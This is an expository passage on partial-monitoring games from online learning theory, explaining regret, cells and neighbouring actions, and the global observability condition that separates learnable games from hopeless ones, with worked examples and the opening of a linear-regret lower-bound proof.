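# Global observability and hopeless games in partial monitoring

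## What is a partial-monitoring game, and how is the learner scored?

A partial-monitoring game is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which the decision-maker, called the learner, does not see its losses. In each round, the learner picks an action and an opponent picks an outcome. Together, these choices determine a loss and a feedback symbol. The learner suffers the loss but observes only the symbol, which may carry a lot of information about the loss or none at all. The model belongs to game theory and to online learning, the part of machine-learning theory that studies sequential decisions on data that need not follow any statistical law.

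Piccolboni and Schindelhauer (2000), in *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss*, proved that games with finitely many actions and outcomes split into two groups. In one group, the learner has a strategy whose average loss per round is, in the long run, no higher than that of the best single action. In the other, every strategy has some sequence of outcomes on which its total loss exceeds that of the best single action by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. The algebraic condition that separates the groups is now called global observability.

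Two practical problems motivated the theorem. The first was bandwidth allocation, where a server must decide how fast to send data over a link whose free capacity keeps changing. Typical network protocols report only whether congestion occurred, for instance through a dropped packet, so when the data gets through, the feedback does not show how much capacity went unused. The second was quality control in a factory where the only way to test an item is to destroy it. Shipping a defective item and destroying a working one are both bad, and customer complaints may come late or never. When the plant runs well, defects are rare and it seems best to test very little, but a breakdown could then go unnoticed for a long time.

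To cover both problems in a single framework, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer treated the loss and the feedback as two separate functions. Rustichini had already studied such games in 1999, but scored the learner in a different way. In *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) credit Rustichini's work as the earliest.

### The two matrices

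A finite game has N actions, M outcomes and two N × M matrices. For each action i and outcome j, the loss matrix L gives a number L(i, j) and the feedback matrix H gives a symbol H(i, j). Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, set out the protocol that most later work follows. Both players know L and H before play begins. In each round t, from 1 to T, the learner chooses an action I_t while the opponent simultaneously chooses an outcome J_t. The learner then suffers the loss L(I_t, J_t) but is shown only the symbol H(I_t, J_t), not the loss or the outcome.

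The learner knows L, so it is uncertain only about the outcome. If it could work out the outcome from the symbol, it could look up the loss of every action, including the one it just played.

The running example is a spam filter from *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018). For each email, the filter can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know". It loses 1 if it answers "spam" or "not spam" and is wrong. Answering "don't know" always incurs a fixed loss c, but it is the only answer that gives the filter useful feedback. One can think of c as the inconvenience to the user of being asked for the correct label.

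| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Feedback if spam | Feedback if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spam" | 0 | 1 | a | a |
| "not spam" | 1 | 0 | a | a |
| "don't know" | c | c | a | b |

The learner knows which action it took, so the symbols a and b matter only for showing which entries *within a row* of H are equal. Renaming the symbols in a row changes nothing, so the theory replaces each row with a table of zeros and ones, called the signal matrix of that action.

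Two older models are special cases. If every row of H consists of M different symbols, the learner can determine the outcome after each round, whichever action it chose. This is the full-information game, also known as prediction with expert advice. If H = L, the learner sees its own loss, and the game is a bandit game, named after a gambler who tries several slot machines and sees only what the chosen machine pays.

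The match with the classical bandit problem is imperfect because, as Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, the classical gambler does not know L in advance. A learner who knows L can sometimes deduce more than its own loss. For example, if two actions have losses (0, 1) and (1, 0) and H = L, the loss from either action reveals the outcome, so this "bandit" game is a full-information game.

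The factory's problem fits neither model. Let the outcomes be "defective" and "working". Shipping has losses (1, 0) and feedback (a, a), while testing has losses (0, 1) and feedback (a, b), so only testing reveals the outcome. This game is known as apple tasting. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) describe a learner who sorts apples into "good for sale" and "rotten" but can check only those classed as rotten, because an opened apple can't be sold. In a recent variant, a service has one cheap and one expensive language model. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, model this as a game in which serving the cheap model's answer never reveals whether it was right, but paying to query the expensive model does.

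### Why regret and not total loss

The learner's total loss is a poor score because the opponent can make it large no matter what the learner does. As Antos and colleagues put it, an absolute guarantee is too much to ask. Suppose that in the spam game the opponent tosses a fair coin for each email. Every guess then has an expected loss of 1/2 and every "don't know" has a loss of c, so the expected total is at least T times the smaller of c and 1/2, whatever strategy the learner uses.

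The standard answer is to compare the learner with someone who had to stick to one action throughout but could choose it after seeing all the outcomes. The difference is the regret:

R_T = Σ_t L(I_t, J_t) − min_i Σ_t L(i, J_t).

Suppose 30 of 100 emails are spam and c = 0.4. Always answering "not spam" loses 30, always answering "don't know" loses 40, and always answering "spam" loses 70, so the benchmark is 30. A filter that answers "don't know" on the first ten emails, finds that three of them are spam, and answers "not spam" from then on loses 4 on the first ten and 27 on the rest. Its total loss is 31, so its regret is 1. If all 100 emails were spam, a filter that answered "don't know" ten times and then "spam" would lose only 4, but its regret would also be 4 because the benchmark would be 0.

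Regret compares the learner with the best single fixed action. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer concede that this comparison looks restrictive, but reply that the fixed action is chosen with the whole sequence in view, which is far more than the learner ever knows. That is fair, but a learner with small regret can still perform poorly. If the first half of the emails is spam and the second half is not, each constant guess is wrong half the time, and a learner can match that without noticing the change. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe a tougher version that compares the learner with a class of action sequences. The dividing line that Piccolboni and Schindelhauer found concerns regret against the best constant action.

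Adding the same number to every entry in a column of L shifts the learner's loss and the benchmark by the same amount, so the regret doesn't change. Regret therefore depends only on the differences between the rows of L. In the factory game, subtracting the shipping row from both rows gives shipping losses of (0, 0) and testing losses of (−1, 1). The feedback from a test identifies the loss of that test, and the loss of shipping is always zero, so the learner can in effect see every loss it suffers. This turns a game with hidden losses into a bandit game with the same regret. Antos and colleagues use this trick to reduce a family of two-action games to bandits.

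### Minimax regret and Hannan consistency

The learner has to randomise, even with full information. Suppose the only actions are the two guesses and the learner follows a deterministic rule. An opponent who knows the rule can work out each guess beforehand and choose the other outcome. The learner then loses T, while one of the two constant guesses loses at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. If the learner draws its guesses at random, the opponent can no longer work them out beforehand, and the learner is scored by its expected regret over those draws.

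Different sequences of outcomes give different expected regrets. The minimax regret of a game is what the best strategy can guarantee on the sequence that is worst for it:

R_T(G) = inf_A sup_{J_1, …, J_T} E[R_T],

where A ranges over all randomised strategies and the supremum is over all sequences of T outcomes. It can never be negative, because the opponent may repeat one outcome forever, and against a constant outcome nobody beats the best constant action. The minimax regret depends only on L, H and T, so it measures how hard the game itself is.

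If the minimax regret grows more slowly than T, the extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of T^{3/4} is about 32,000 over a million rounds, or 0.03 per round. A game is called hopeless if its minimax regret grows in proportion to T, which means that the extra loss per round does not shrink however long the learner plays.

A related notion is Hannan consistency, named after James Hannan, who designed the first learning algorithm with sublinear regret for finite games with full feedback. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call a strategy Hannan consistent if its average regret per round tends to zero with probability one, whatever the opponent does. *Regret minimization under partial monitoring* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2006) states its results in these terms. Some papers, including those by Antos and colleagues and Bartók and colleagues, use the phrase more loosely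 for any regret that is sublinear in T. Minimax regret is an expectation at a fixed horizon T, and the best strategy may depend on T. Hannan consistency is a property of one strategy that plays indefinitely, and it concerns the regret that actually occurs, not just its expected value.

### What kind of opponent?

The definition of minimax regret above assumes an *oblivious* adversary, which can choose any sequence of outcomes but must fix it before the first round. This assumption is reasonable when the learner's actions don't affect later outcomes, as in weather forecasting. A *non-oblivious* adversary may react to the learner's past actions, as other traders in a market might. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer allow for an opponent that knows the learner's strategy and the full history of play.

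With full information, the distinction between oblivious and reacting opponents matters little. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if a learner computes its probabilities from past outcomes alone, its guarantee against an oblivious opponent also holds against one that reacts, with a small correction for chance. The argument does not transfer directly to partial monitoring, where the learner's probabilities depend on past feedback, which depends on its own earlier actions. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi therefore analyse their partial-monitoring strategy against a reacting opponent from the start.

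A *stochastic* opponent draws each outcome independently from one probability distribution p, which the learner does not know. In this setting, Bartók and colleagues compare the learner with the action whose *expected* loss under p is smallest, rather than the action that did best on the outcomes drawn. This benchmark is a little easier to match, because an action chosen in hindsight can also benefit from chance variation in the outcomes. Any bound on expected regret that holds for every sequence of outcomes therefore also holds against every stochastic opponent. So to prove that no strategy does well against all sequences, it is enough to show that none does well against all distributions p.

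### Cells, and the kinds of action

Distributions over outcomes are also useful when an adversary chooses the outcomes. The loss vector of action i, written ℓ_i, is the i-th row of L. Under an outcome distribution p, the expected loss of action i is the inner product ⟨ℓ_i, p⟩. If p is the vector of outcome frequencies over T rounds, the total loss of playing i in every round is exactly T⟨ℓ_i, p⟩. The benchmark therefore doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes, and the best action in hindsight is determined by where p lies in the space of distributions.

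The *cell* of action i, written C_i, is the set of distributions under which i is optimal, ties included. It consists of the distributions p that satisfy ⟨ℓ_i − ℓ_j, p⟩ ≤ 0 for every other action j. These inequalities are linear, so every nonempty cell is a convex polytope. Every distribution has at least one optimal action, so the cells cover the space of distributions, which has dimension M − 1 because the M probabilities must sum to one.

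Actions are classified by the dimension of their cells. A *Pareto-optimal* action has a cell of full dimension, M − 1. A *dominated* action has an empty cell, so it is never optimal. A *degenerate* action has a nonempty cell of lower dimension. It is optimal under some distributions, but some other action always ties with it there. *Duplicate* actions have identical loss vectors, but they need not be interchangeable because one may give better feedback than the other.

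These definitions are from Bartók and colleagues, and Balagopalan and colleagues still used them in 2026. Antos and colleagues, however, count degenerate actions as dominated.

Two Pareto-optimal actions are *neighbouring* if their cells share a boundary of dimension M − 2. The two actions are equally good on that boundary, and each is better on its own side. With three outcomes, the space of distributions is a triangle, the cells of Pareto-optimal actions are polygons inside it, and two actions are neighbours if their polygons share part of an edge, not just a corner. If the learner has to name one of three outcomes and loses 1 for a wrong answer, the cell of each answer is the region where that outcome is the most likely. The three regions meet at the centre of the triangle, and each pair shares a segment from the centre to the middle of a side, so all three actions are neighbours.

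The spam filter has two outcomes, so the distributions over them form a line segment. Let q be the share of spam, from 0 to 1. The average loss is 1 − q for answering "spam", q for "not spam", and c for "don't know", whatever the value of q. Each answer's cell is the set of q for which its average loss is the smallest of the three.

| Price c | Cell of "not spam" | Cell of "don't know" | Cell of "spam" | Neighbouring pairs |
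|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | q = 0 | 0 ≤ q ≤ 1 | q = 1 | none |
| 0 < c < 1/2 | 0 ≤ q ≤ c | c ≤ q ≤ 1 − c | 1 − c ≤ q ≤ 1 | "don't know" with each guess |
| c = 1/2 | 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/2 | q = 1/2 | 1/2 ≤ q ≤ 1 | "not spam" and "spam" |
| c > 1/2 | 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/2 | empty | 1/2 ≤ q ≤ 1 | "not spam" and "spam" |

When c is small, say 0.2, asking is the best policy for any share of spam between 20% and 80%. All three actions are then Pareto-optimal, and the cell of "don't know" lies between the cells of the two guesses, which are therefore not neighbours. As c rises, the middle cell shrinks until, at c = 1/2, it is a single point and "don't know" is degenerate. Above 1/2, "don't know" is dominated, and the cells of the two guesses meet at q = 1/2. At c = 0, asking incurs no loss and is never worse than guessing, so a filter that always asks has no regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that the minimax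 regret also grows at a different rate above c = 1/2 than just below it.

When c > 1/2, a filter that knows q would never choose "don't know". But a filter that doesn't know q has to find out whether q is above or below 1/2, and "don't know" is the only action whose feedback depends on the outcome. Deleting this dominated action would therefore remove the learner's only source of information. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer found the same problem in an example of their own and warned against simply leaving such actions out.

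The cells depend only on L. If the feedback for "don't know" were (a, a) instead of (a, b), every cell in the table would stay the same, but for c > 0 the filter could not tell which of them contained the true share of spam. With full information, by contrast, the learner can keep its regret sublinear for any L. Most games lie between these extremes, with feedback that gives partial information about the outcome. Even so, in the version of their paper published in 2001, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer show that either some strategy keeps the regret within order T^{3/4}(ln T)^{1/2}, or no strategy avoids regret of order T. Which pairs (L, H) allow regret that grows more slowly than T?

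## What does global observability require?

Regret can grow more slowly than T exactly when the feedback lets the learner estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbouring actions. The feedback need not reveal the outcome or even the learner's own loss. Global observability formalizes this requirement. Losses are numbers but feedback consists of arbitrary symbols, so the definition first turns the symbols into vectors that can be compared with the loss vectors.

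### Signal matrices

If row i of H contains s_i different symbols, the signal matrix S_i has one row for each symbol and one column for each outcome. An entry is 1 if its column's outcome produces its row's symbol when the learner plays i, and 0 otherwise.

The spam game has two outcomes, ordered here as "spam", "not spam". The answer "don't know" has feedback (a, b), so its signal matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each of the two guesses has feedback (a, a), so its signal matrix has the single row (1, 1).

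Each outcome produces exactly one symbol, so every column of S_i contains exactly one 1, and the rows of S_i add up to the all-ones vector. If p is a distribution over outcomes, S_i p is therefore the distribution of symbols the learner sees when it plays i. If 30% of emails are spam, a filter that answers "don't know" sees symbol a 30% of the time and symbol b 70% of the time. A filter that guesses always sees symbol a, whatever the share of spam.

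A learner who plays action i can learn nothing about the outcome distribution p beyond the vector S_i p. Balagopalan and colleagues note that an action distinguishes two candidate distributions only to the extent that it produces different symbol frequencies under them. Their algorithm builds on this by keeping an estimate of the outcome distribution, but their guarantee only requires the symbol frequencies computed from that estimate to be accurate. The estimate may stay far from the true distribution, because very different outcome distributions can produce the same symbol frequencies.

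### Three forms of one condition

Let i and j be neighbouring actions. The following statements about them are equivalent, and a game is globally observable if they hold for every neighbouring pair.

- (a) Span: the loss difference ℓ_i − ℓ_j is a linear combination of the rows of the signal matrices S_1, …, S_N.
- (b) Scores: there is a function v, which assigns a number to each action and symbol, such that Σ_k v(k, H(k, y)) = L(i, y) − L(j, y) for every outcome y.
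- (c) No invisible shift: if a vector w satisfies S_k w = 0 for every action k, then ⟨ℓ_i − ℓ_j, w⟩ = 0.

Bartók and colleagues use the span form. *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* (2024) defines the condition through scores, as do Balagopalan and colleagues, who call v a witness function. Invisible shifts appear in Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's proof that some games are hopeless. In every form, the loss differences are between neighbouring actions only, but the signals may come from any action, including a dominated one. Some of these papers instead state the condition for all pairs of actions, which can make it stricter.

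The span form and the score form are the same equation, with the scores as the coefficients of the linear combination. A linear combination of the rows of all the signal matrices has the form Σ_k S_kᵀ v_k, where the vector v_k holds one coefficient v(k, σ) for each symbol σ of action k. Column y of S_k has its only 1 in the row for the symbol H(k, y), so action k contributes v(k, H(k, y)) to the entry for outcome y. Summed over all actions, that entry is Σ_k v(k, H(k, y)).

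To bring in the invisible shifts, it helps to stack all the signal matrices into one tall matrix S, as Gajane and Urvoy (2015), in *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game*, do. The condition S_k w = 0 for every k then becomes S w = 0. If the loss difference is in the span, so that ℓ_i − ℓ_j = Sᵀv, then any such w gives

⟨ℓ_i − ℓ_j, w⟩ = ⟨Sᵀv, w⟩ = ⟨v, S w⟩ = 0.

For the converse, suppose the loss difference ℓ_i − ℓ_j is not in the span. Write it as z + w, where z is in the span and w is perpendicular to it. Then w is nonzero, and S w = 0 because w is perpendicular to every row of S. But ⟨ℓ_i − ℓ_j, w⟩ = ⟨z, w⟩ + ⟨w, w⟩ = ⟨w, w⟩ > 0, so w is an invisible shift that changes the loss difference. Lattimore and Szepesvári use the same split in their textbook *Bandit Algorithms* to pass from scores to shifts.

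### What the scores and the shifts mean

The scores tell the learner how to estimate a loss difference. Suppose that in some round it plays each action k with a positive probability π_k. When it has played k and seen the symbol σ, it writes down v(k, σ)/π_k. If the outcome was y, the expected value of this number is

Σ_k π_k · v(k, H(k, y))/π_k = Σ_k v(k, H(k, y)) = L(i, y) − L(j, y).

The estimate from a single round may be far from the true difference, but its average over the learner's random choice of action equals the true difference. The outcome y is fixed in this average, so an adversary may have chosen it, and outcomes need not follow a stable distribution. Lattimore and Szepesvári also note that an estimate computed from one round's action and symbol can be unbiased for every outcome only if there are scores that satisfy the score equation.

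An invisible shift w is a change in the outcome distribution that the learner can never detect. It is perpendicular to every row of S, and some of those rows sum to the all-ones vector, so the entries of w sum to zero. Therefore, if every outcome has positive probability under p and ε is small enough, p + εw is also a probability distribution, and every action produces the same symbol frequencies under it as under p. If the shift also changes the difference in expected loss between two neighbouring actions, the learner cannot detect that change, however long it plays.

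Checking neighbours is enough to cover all Pareto-optimal actions. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that a chain of neighbours links any two Pareto-optimal actions with different loss vectors, and the loss differences along the chain add up to the difference between its ends. For example, when asking has a loss of 0.2 in the spam game, the two guesses are not neighbours, but each is a neighbour of "don't know". The learner can therefore estimate how "spam" compares with "don't know" and how "don't know" compares with "not spam", and add the results. It never needs to know how much a dominated action loses, since it already knows from L that some other action is better.

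A game without any neighbouring pairs, such as the spam game with c = 0, meets the condition automatically.

### Why differences are enough

In a full-information game, every signal matrix is the identity matrix up to the order of its rows, so the rows span all vectors and the condition holds for any L. In a bandit game, the symbol is the loss itself, so the learner can estimate the difference between the losses of actions i and j with the score v(i, σ) = σ, v(j, σ) = −σ, and zero for all other actions. Bandit games are therefore globally observable too.

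It would be natural to guess that the learner must always be able to estimate losses before it can compare them. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a small game in which it cannot:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of action 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Loss of action 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Feedback of action 1 | a | b | a | b |
| Feedback of action 2 | b | a | b | a |

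A learner that plays action 1 and sees feedback a knows that the outcome was 1 or 3, so it has lost either 0 or 10. It can never find out which, because neither action separates these two outcomes. But in both cases, action 1's loss is 1 less than action 2's. If the learner sees b instead, action 1's loss is 1 more. The scores v(1, a) = −1 and v(1, b) = 1, with zeros for action 2, therefore satisfy the condition.

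The shift w = (1, 0, −1, 0) moves probability from outcome 3 to outcome 1 without changing either action's symbol frequencies. Per unit of probability moved, each action's expected loss falls by 10, so the difference between their losses stays the same. The learner therefore cannot determine its absolute loss, but it can track its regret exactly.

Duelling bandits are a more practical case. In each round, the learner chooses two slot machines (or the same one twice) and receives the average of their payouts, but is told only which paid more, or that they tied. Gajane and Urvoy wrote this as a partial-monitoring game to classify it. The setup suits situations in which people find it easier to compare two things than to rate either, such as when they say they prefer tennis to football.

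Every duel is a tie when all machines pay 0, and also when all machines pay 1, so the learner can't distinguish the worst possible round from the best. But if each payout is either 0 or 1, the learner can still compare the gains of two choices. The gain from choosing machines i and k differs from the gain from choosing j and k by half the difference between the payouts of i and j, because k contributes equally to both. The learner can measure this difference with a duel between i and j, scoring 1/2 if i wins, −1/2 if j wins, and 0 for a tie. If two choices have no machine in common, the learner can swap one machine at a time and add the two differences.

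This relies on there being only two possible payouts, so that the winner of a duel always wins by the same margin. Suppose machines could also pay 1/2. If all the other machines pay 0, every duel has the same result whether machine 1 pays 1 or 1/2. But its advantage is twice as large when it pays 1, so no scores could be right in both cases, and the game would not be globally observable.

### The spam filter with and without its third answer

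With outcomes in the order "spam", "not spam", the guess "spam" has the loss vector (0, 1) and the guess "not spam" has (1, 0). Their difference is (−1, 1). When c is at least 1/2, these two guesses are the only neighbouring pair, so this is the only difference to check.

The signal matrix of "don't know" has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and (−1, 1) is the second row minus the first. The scores are therefore −1 when the filter asks and learns that the email was spam, 1 when it asks and learns that it wasn't, and 0 when it guesses. If the filter asks about each email with probability 0.1, it divides these scores by 0.1 and records −10 or 10 when it asks and 0 when it guesses. If 300 of 1,000 emails are spam, it will ask about 30 spam emails and 70 others on average, so the expected total is −300 + 700 = 400. This equals the difference between the loss from always answering "spam", which is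 700, and the loss from always answering "not spam", which is 300, even though the estimate uses only rounds in which the filter gave neither answer.

When c is between 0 and 1/2, each neighbouring pair consists of "don't know" and one of the guesses. For c = 0.2, the loss of "don't know" minus the loss of "spam" is (0.2, −0.8), and these two numbers can again serve as the scores for the two symbols that asking produces. The game is globally observable for any c because the signals span both dimensions.

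Without the "don't know" action, the only signal vector left is (1, 1), and the loss difference between the two guesses, (−1, 1), is not a multiple of it. Moving probability from legitimate email to spam, in the direction w = (1, −1), doesn't change the feedback from either guess, but it changes their loss difference by −2 per unit of probability moved. Lattimore and Szepesvári give this two-action game as their example of a hopeless game.

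### Three prices

Global observability can hold even when no single action reveals everything, as one does in the spam game. Bartók and colleagues illustrate this with dynamic pricing, in which a seller names a price and the buyer has a secret limit. If the price is within the limit, the buyer accepts and the seller's loss is the limit minus the price, which is the extra money it could have charged. If the price is above the limit, there is no sale and the seller's loss is a constant c. The seller learns only whether the buyer accepted (y) or refused (n).

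With three prices and c = 2, the game looks like this:

| Price | Loss if the limit is 1, 2, 3 | Feedback if the limit is 1, 2, 3 | Rows of the signal matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | y, y, y | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | 2, 0, 1 | n, y, y | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | 2, 2, 0 | n, n, y | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) |

Every pair of prices is a neighbouring pair. The three cells meet at the point where the limits 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9, and each price has an expected loss of 10/9 there.

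No single price can distinguish all three limits, because the buyer only answers yes or no. No price identifies a buyer with limit 2, because everyone accepts price 1, a buyer with limit 3 also accepts price 2, and a buyer with limit 1 also refuses price 3. But the signals from all the prices together span R³, since they include (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and subtracting (1, 0, 0) from (1, 1, 0) gives (0, 1, 0). If 40% of buyers refuse price 2 and 70% refuse price 3, then 30% must have a limit of exactly 2, even though the seller can't identify any of them.

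Since the signals span the whole space, every loss difference is observable, whatever the losses are. For prices 3 and 1, the loss difference ℓ_3 − ℓ_1 is (2, 1, −2). One choice of scores that recovers it is −1 when a buyer accepts price 2 or price 3, 2 when a buyer refuses price 3, and 0 otherwise.

| Buyer's limit | Score from price 2 | Score from price 3 | Sum | Loss of price 3 minus loss of price 1 |
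|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The seller can name only one price to each buyer, so it never sees both scores in one round. If it picks each price with probability 1/3, it multiplies the scores by 3. For a buyer with limit 2, it then records 0, −3 or 6, depending on the price it named. The average of these values is 1, which is the true difference.

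The learner needs answers to price 2 to compare prices 1 and 3, because the first two entries are equal in every signal vector of prices 1 and 3 but differ in their loss difference, (2, 1, −2). Price 2 can be worse than both when they tie for best. For example, if the limits 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, prices 1 and 3 each have an expected loss of 1.10, while price 2 has 1.15. Global observability allows the learner to use such inferior actions to gather information, but local observability, which affects how fast the regret grows, does not.

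### Losses from 1 to 6

Feedback that is much more detailed can still fail. In another example from Bartók and colleagues, there are two actions and six outcomes, and both actions reveal the outcome except that they never separate outcome 5 from outcome 6:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of action 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Loss of action 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
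| Symbol (either action) | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | z | z |
| Difference, ℓ_2 − ℓ_1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |

The loss of action 1 is the outcome's number, and the loss of action 2 is seven minus that number. Action 1 is therefore optimal when the average outcome is at most 3.5, and action 2 is optimal when it is at least 3.5, so the two actions are neighbours.

Every row of both signal matrices has equal fifth and sixth entries, so every linear combination of these rows does too. The loss difference has −3 in the fifth place and −5 in the sixth, so it isn't in their span. The corresponding invisible shift is w = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1), which changes the loss difference by −3 + 5 = 2 per unit of probability moved.

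Suppose outcome 2 occurs 60% of the time and the symbol z appears the other 40%. If z always stands for outcome 5, the average outcome is 3.2 and action 1 is better. If z always stands for outcome 6, the average is 3.6 and action 2 is better. The game is hopeless because the learner sees the same symbols in both cases and can't tell which action is better.

This game fails the condition because outcomes 5 and 6 look alike but have different loss differences. In the game where the learner's loss might be 0 or 10, every outcome looks like another one, but the condition holds because outcomes that look alike have the same loss difference. If action 2 lost 3 on outcome 6 instead of 1, the loss difference here would be −3 on both outcomes 5 and 6, and the game would be globally observable. The learner still couldn't tell which of the two had occurred, or whether action 1 had just lost 5 or 6.

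### Testing a game by computer

A computer can use the definition to test whether any finite game is globally observable. The test finds the neighbouring pairs, which depend only on L, and checks whether their loss differences are in the span of the signals. Lattimore and Szepesvári set writing a program that classifies games as an exercise for their readers.

Finding the neighbours is a job for linear programming, the standard method of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. To decide whether action i is Pareto-optimal, look for a distribution p under which it beats every action with a different loss vector by as wide a margin t as possible:

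maximise t, subject to Σ_y p_y = 1, p_y ≥ t for every outcome y, and ⟨ℓ_k − ℓ_i, p⟩ ≥ t for every k with ℓ_k ≠ ℓ_i.

If the largest t is positive, i remains strictly better than these rivals when p moves slightly in any direction, so i's cell has full dimension. Otherwise, i is dominated or degenerate.

The test for whether two Pareto-optimal actions i and j with different loss vectors are neighbours adds the constraint ⟨ℓ_i − ℓ_j, p⟩ = 0, which makes them tie, and requires both to beat every other Pareto-optimal action, except duplicates of i and j, by at least t. They are neighbours exactly when the largest t is positive. Degenerate actions must be left out of the comparison, because one can tie with i and j along their whole shared boundary, which would force t to zero and hide a neighbouring pair.

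Bartók and colleagues count N + N² linear programs for the cells and neighbours together, or 10,100 for a game with 100 actions. *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2024) names the commercial solver Gurobi and the Python toolkit PuLP as suitable software for closely related problems, in which an algorithm updates its list of neighbours during play. Small games can be worked out by hand, as the same paper does for apple tasting, where the cells of the two actions meet only at the distribution (0.5, 0.5). A single point has dimension 0, which equals M − 2 when there are two outcomes, so the actions are neighbours.

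The span check for a pair of actions i and j can be done by comparing two matrix ranks, where rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The first is the rank of S, the matrix formed by stacking the signal matrices of all actions, including dominated, degenerate and duplicate ones. The second is the rank of S with ℓ_i − ℓ_j added as an extra row. If the ranks are equal, the new row is in the span and the pair passes. If the second rank is higher by one, the pair fails and the game is not globally observable.

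| Game | Outcomes | Rank of S | Rank with the loss difference added | Globally observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter with "don't know" | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Spam filter without it (two guesses) | 2 | 1 | 2 | no |
| Three prices | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Losses 0, 1, 10, 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Losses 1 to 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | no |

The last two rows show that the rank of S alone doesn't always determine whether a game is globally observable, since rank 2 is enough in one game with four outcomes but rank 5 is not enough in another with six. The exception is when the rank equals M, as with the three prices. The signals then span the whole space, so the game is globally observable whatever its losses are, and there is no need to look for neighbours.

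Chains of neighbours link the Pareto-optimal actions, so all neighbouring pairs pass if and only if all pairs of Pareto-optimal actions pass. To decide global observability, it is therefore enough to find the Pareto-optimal actions with N linear programs and check the loss difference between any one of these actions and each of the others. Finding the neighbours is necessary only to determine how fast the regret grows.

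The rank comparison is sensitive to tiny errors. In the repaired version of the game with losses from 1 to 6, action 2 loses 3 on outcome 6, and the game passes. If that loss were 3.001, the game would fail, even though the loss difference would change by only 0.001 between the two outcomes that look alike. A program that rounds its numbers can get such a case wrong, so it's safer to compute the ranks with exact fractions when the losses are rational.

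Passing the test also doesn't guarantee good estimates. The condition only requires that scores exist, and they may have to be very large, which makes the estimates noisy. For losses between 0 and 1, Lattimore and Szepesvári show that a globally observable game never needs a score larger than √M · N^(M/2). This bound is 9 for a game with three actions and three outcomes, but about 45 billion for one with 10 actions and 20 outcomes. It may be far too high for a particular game. In the pricing game, with the losses halved to fit this range, no score for comparing prices 1 and 3 has to exceed 1. But in some games the scores do have to grow exponentially. Another of Lattimore and Szepesvári's exercises is to construct globally observable games with only two feedback symbols in which the scores must grow at least in proportion to 2^(M/2).

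## Why does failure of the condition force linear regret?

If a game is not globally observable, the opponent can draw outcomes from either of two distributions that look the same to the learner, whatever it plays, but have different best actions. The learner behaves the same way under both, so it does badly under at least one of them. No later feedback reveals the mistake, so its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

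### Matching pennies in the dark

*Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) takes the simplest case from earlier work by Vianney Perchet and calls it matching pennies in the dark. The learner and the opponent each choose 1 or 2. The learner loses 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise, and always sees the same symbol. Apart from the names of the actions, this is the spam filter without its "don't know" answer.

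Suppose the opponent either plays 1 in every round or plays 2 in every round. The learner sees the same thing in both cases, so the expected number of rounds in which it plays action 1, n_1, is also the same. If the opponent always plays 1, action 2 would have lost nothing, and the learner's expected regret is n_1. If the opponent always plays 2, the expected regret is T − n_1. The two regrets add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more.

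No opponent can force an expected regret above T/2, because a learner that tosses a fair coin in each round has an expected loss of T/2 on any sequence, and the best constant action can't lose less than 0. The minimax regret of this game is therefore exactly T/2. Lattimore considers the usual benchmark too strict for such games and also studies a weaker one.

A game with only two outcomes can be hopeless only if no action reveals anything about the outcome. Antos and colleagues point out that each action in such a game reveals either the outcome or nothing. In their classification, the hopeless games are those that have at least two Pareto-optimal actions with different losses but no action that reveals the outcome. With more outcomes, a game can give plenty of feedback and still be hopeless, so the general proof requires finding two outcome distributions that this feedback doesn't distinguish.

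### Two distributions that look the same

If a game is not globally observable, it has a pair of neighbouring actions, i and j, and an invisible shift w that changes the difference between their losses. That is, S_k w = 0 for every action k, but ⟨ℓ_i − ℓ_j, w⟩ ≠ 0. We can scale w so that this inner product equals 1. As with any invisible shift, the entries of w sum to zero, so adding a multiple of w to a distribution keeps the total probability at 1.

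The opponent also needs a distribution p under which actions i and j are both optimal and every outcome has positive probability. The positive probabilities leave room to shift p in the direction of w or −w.

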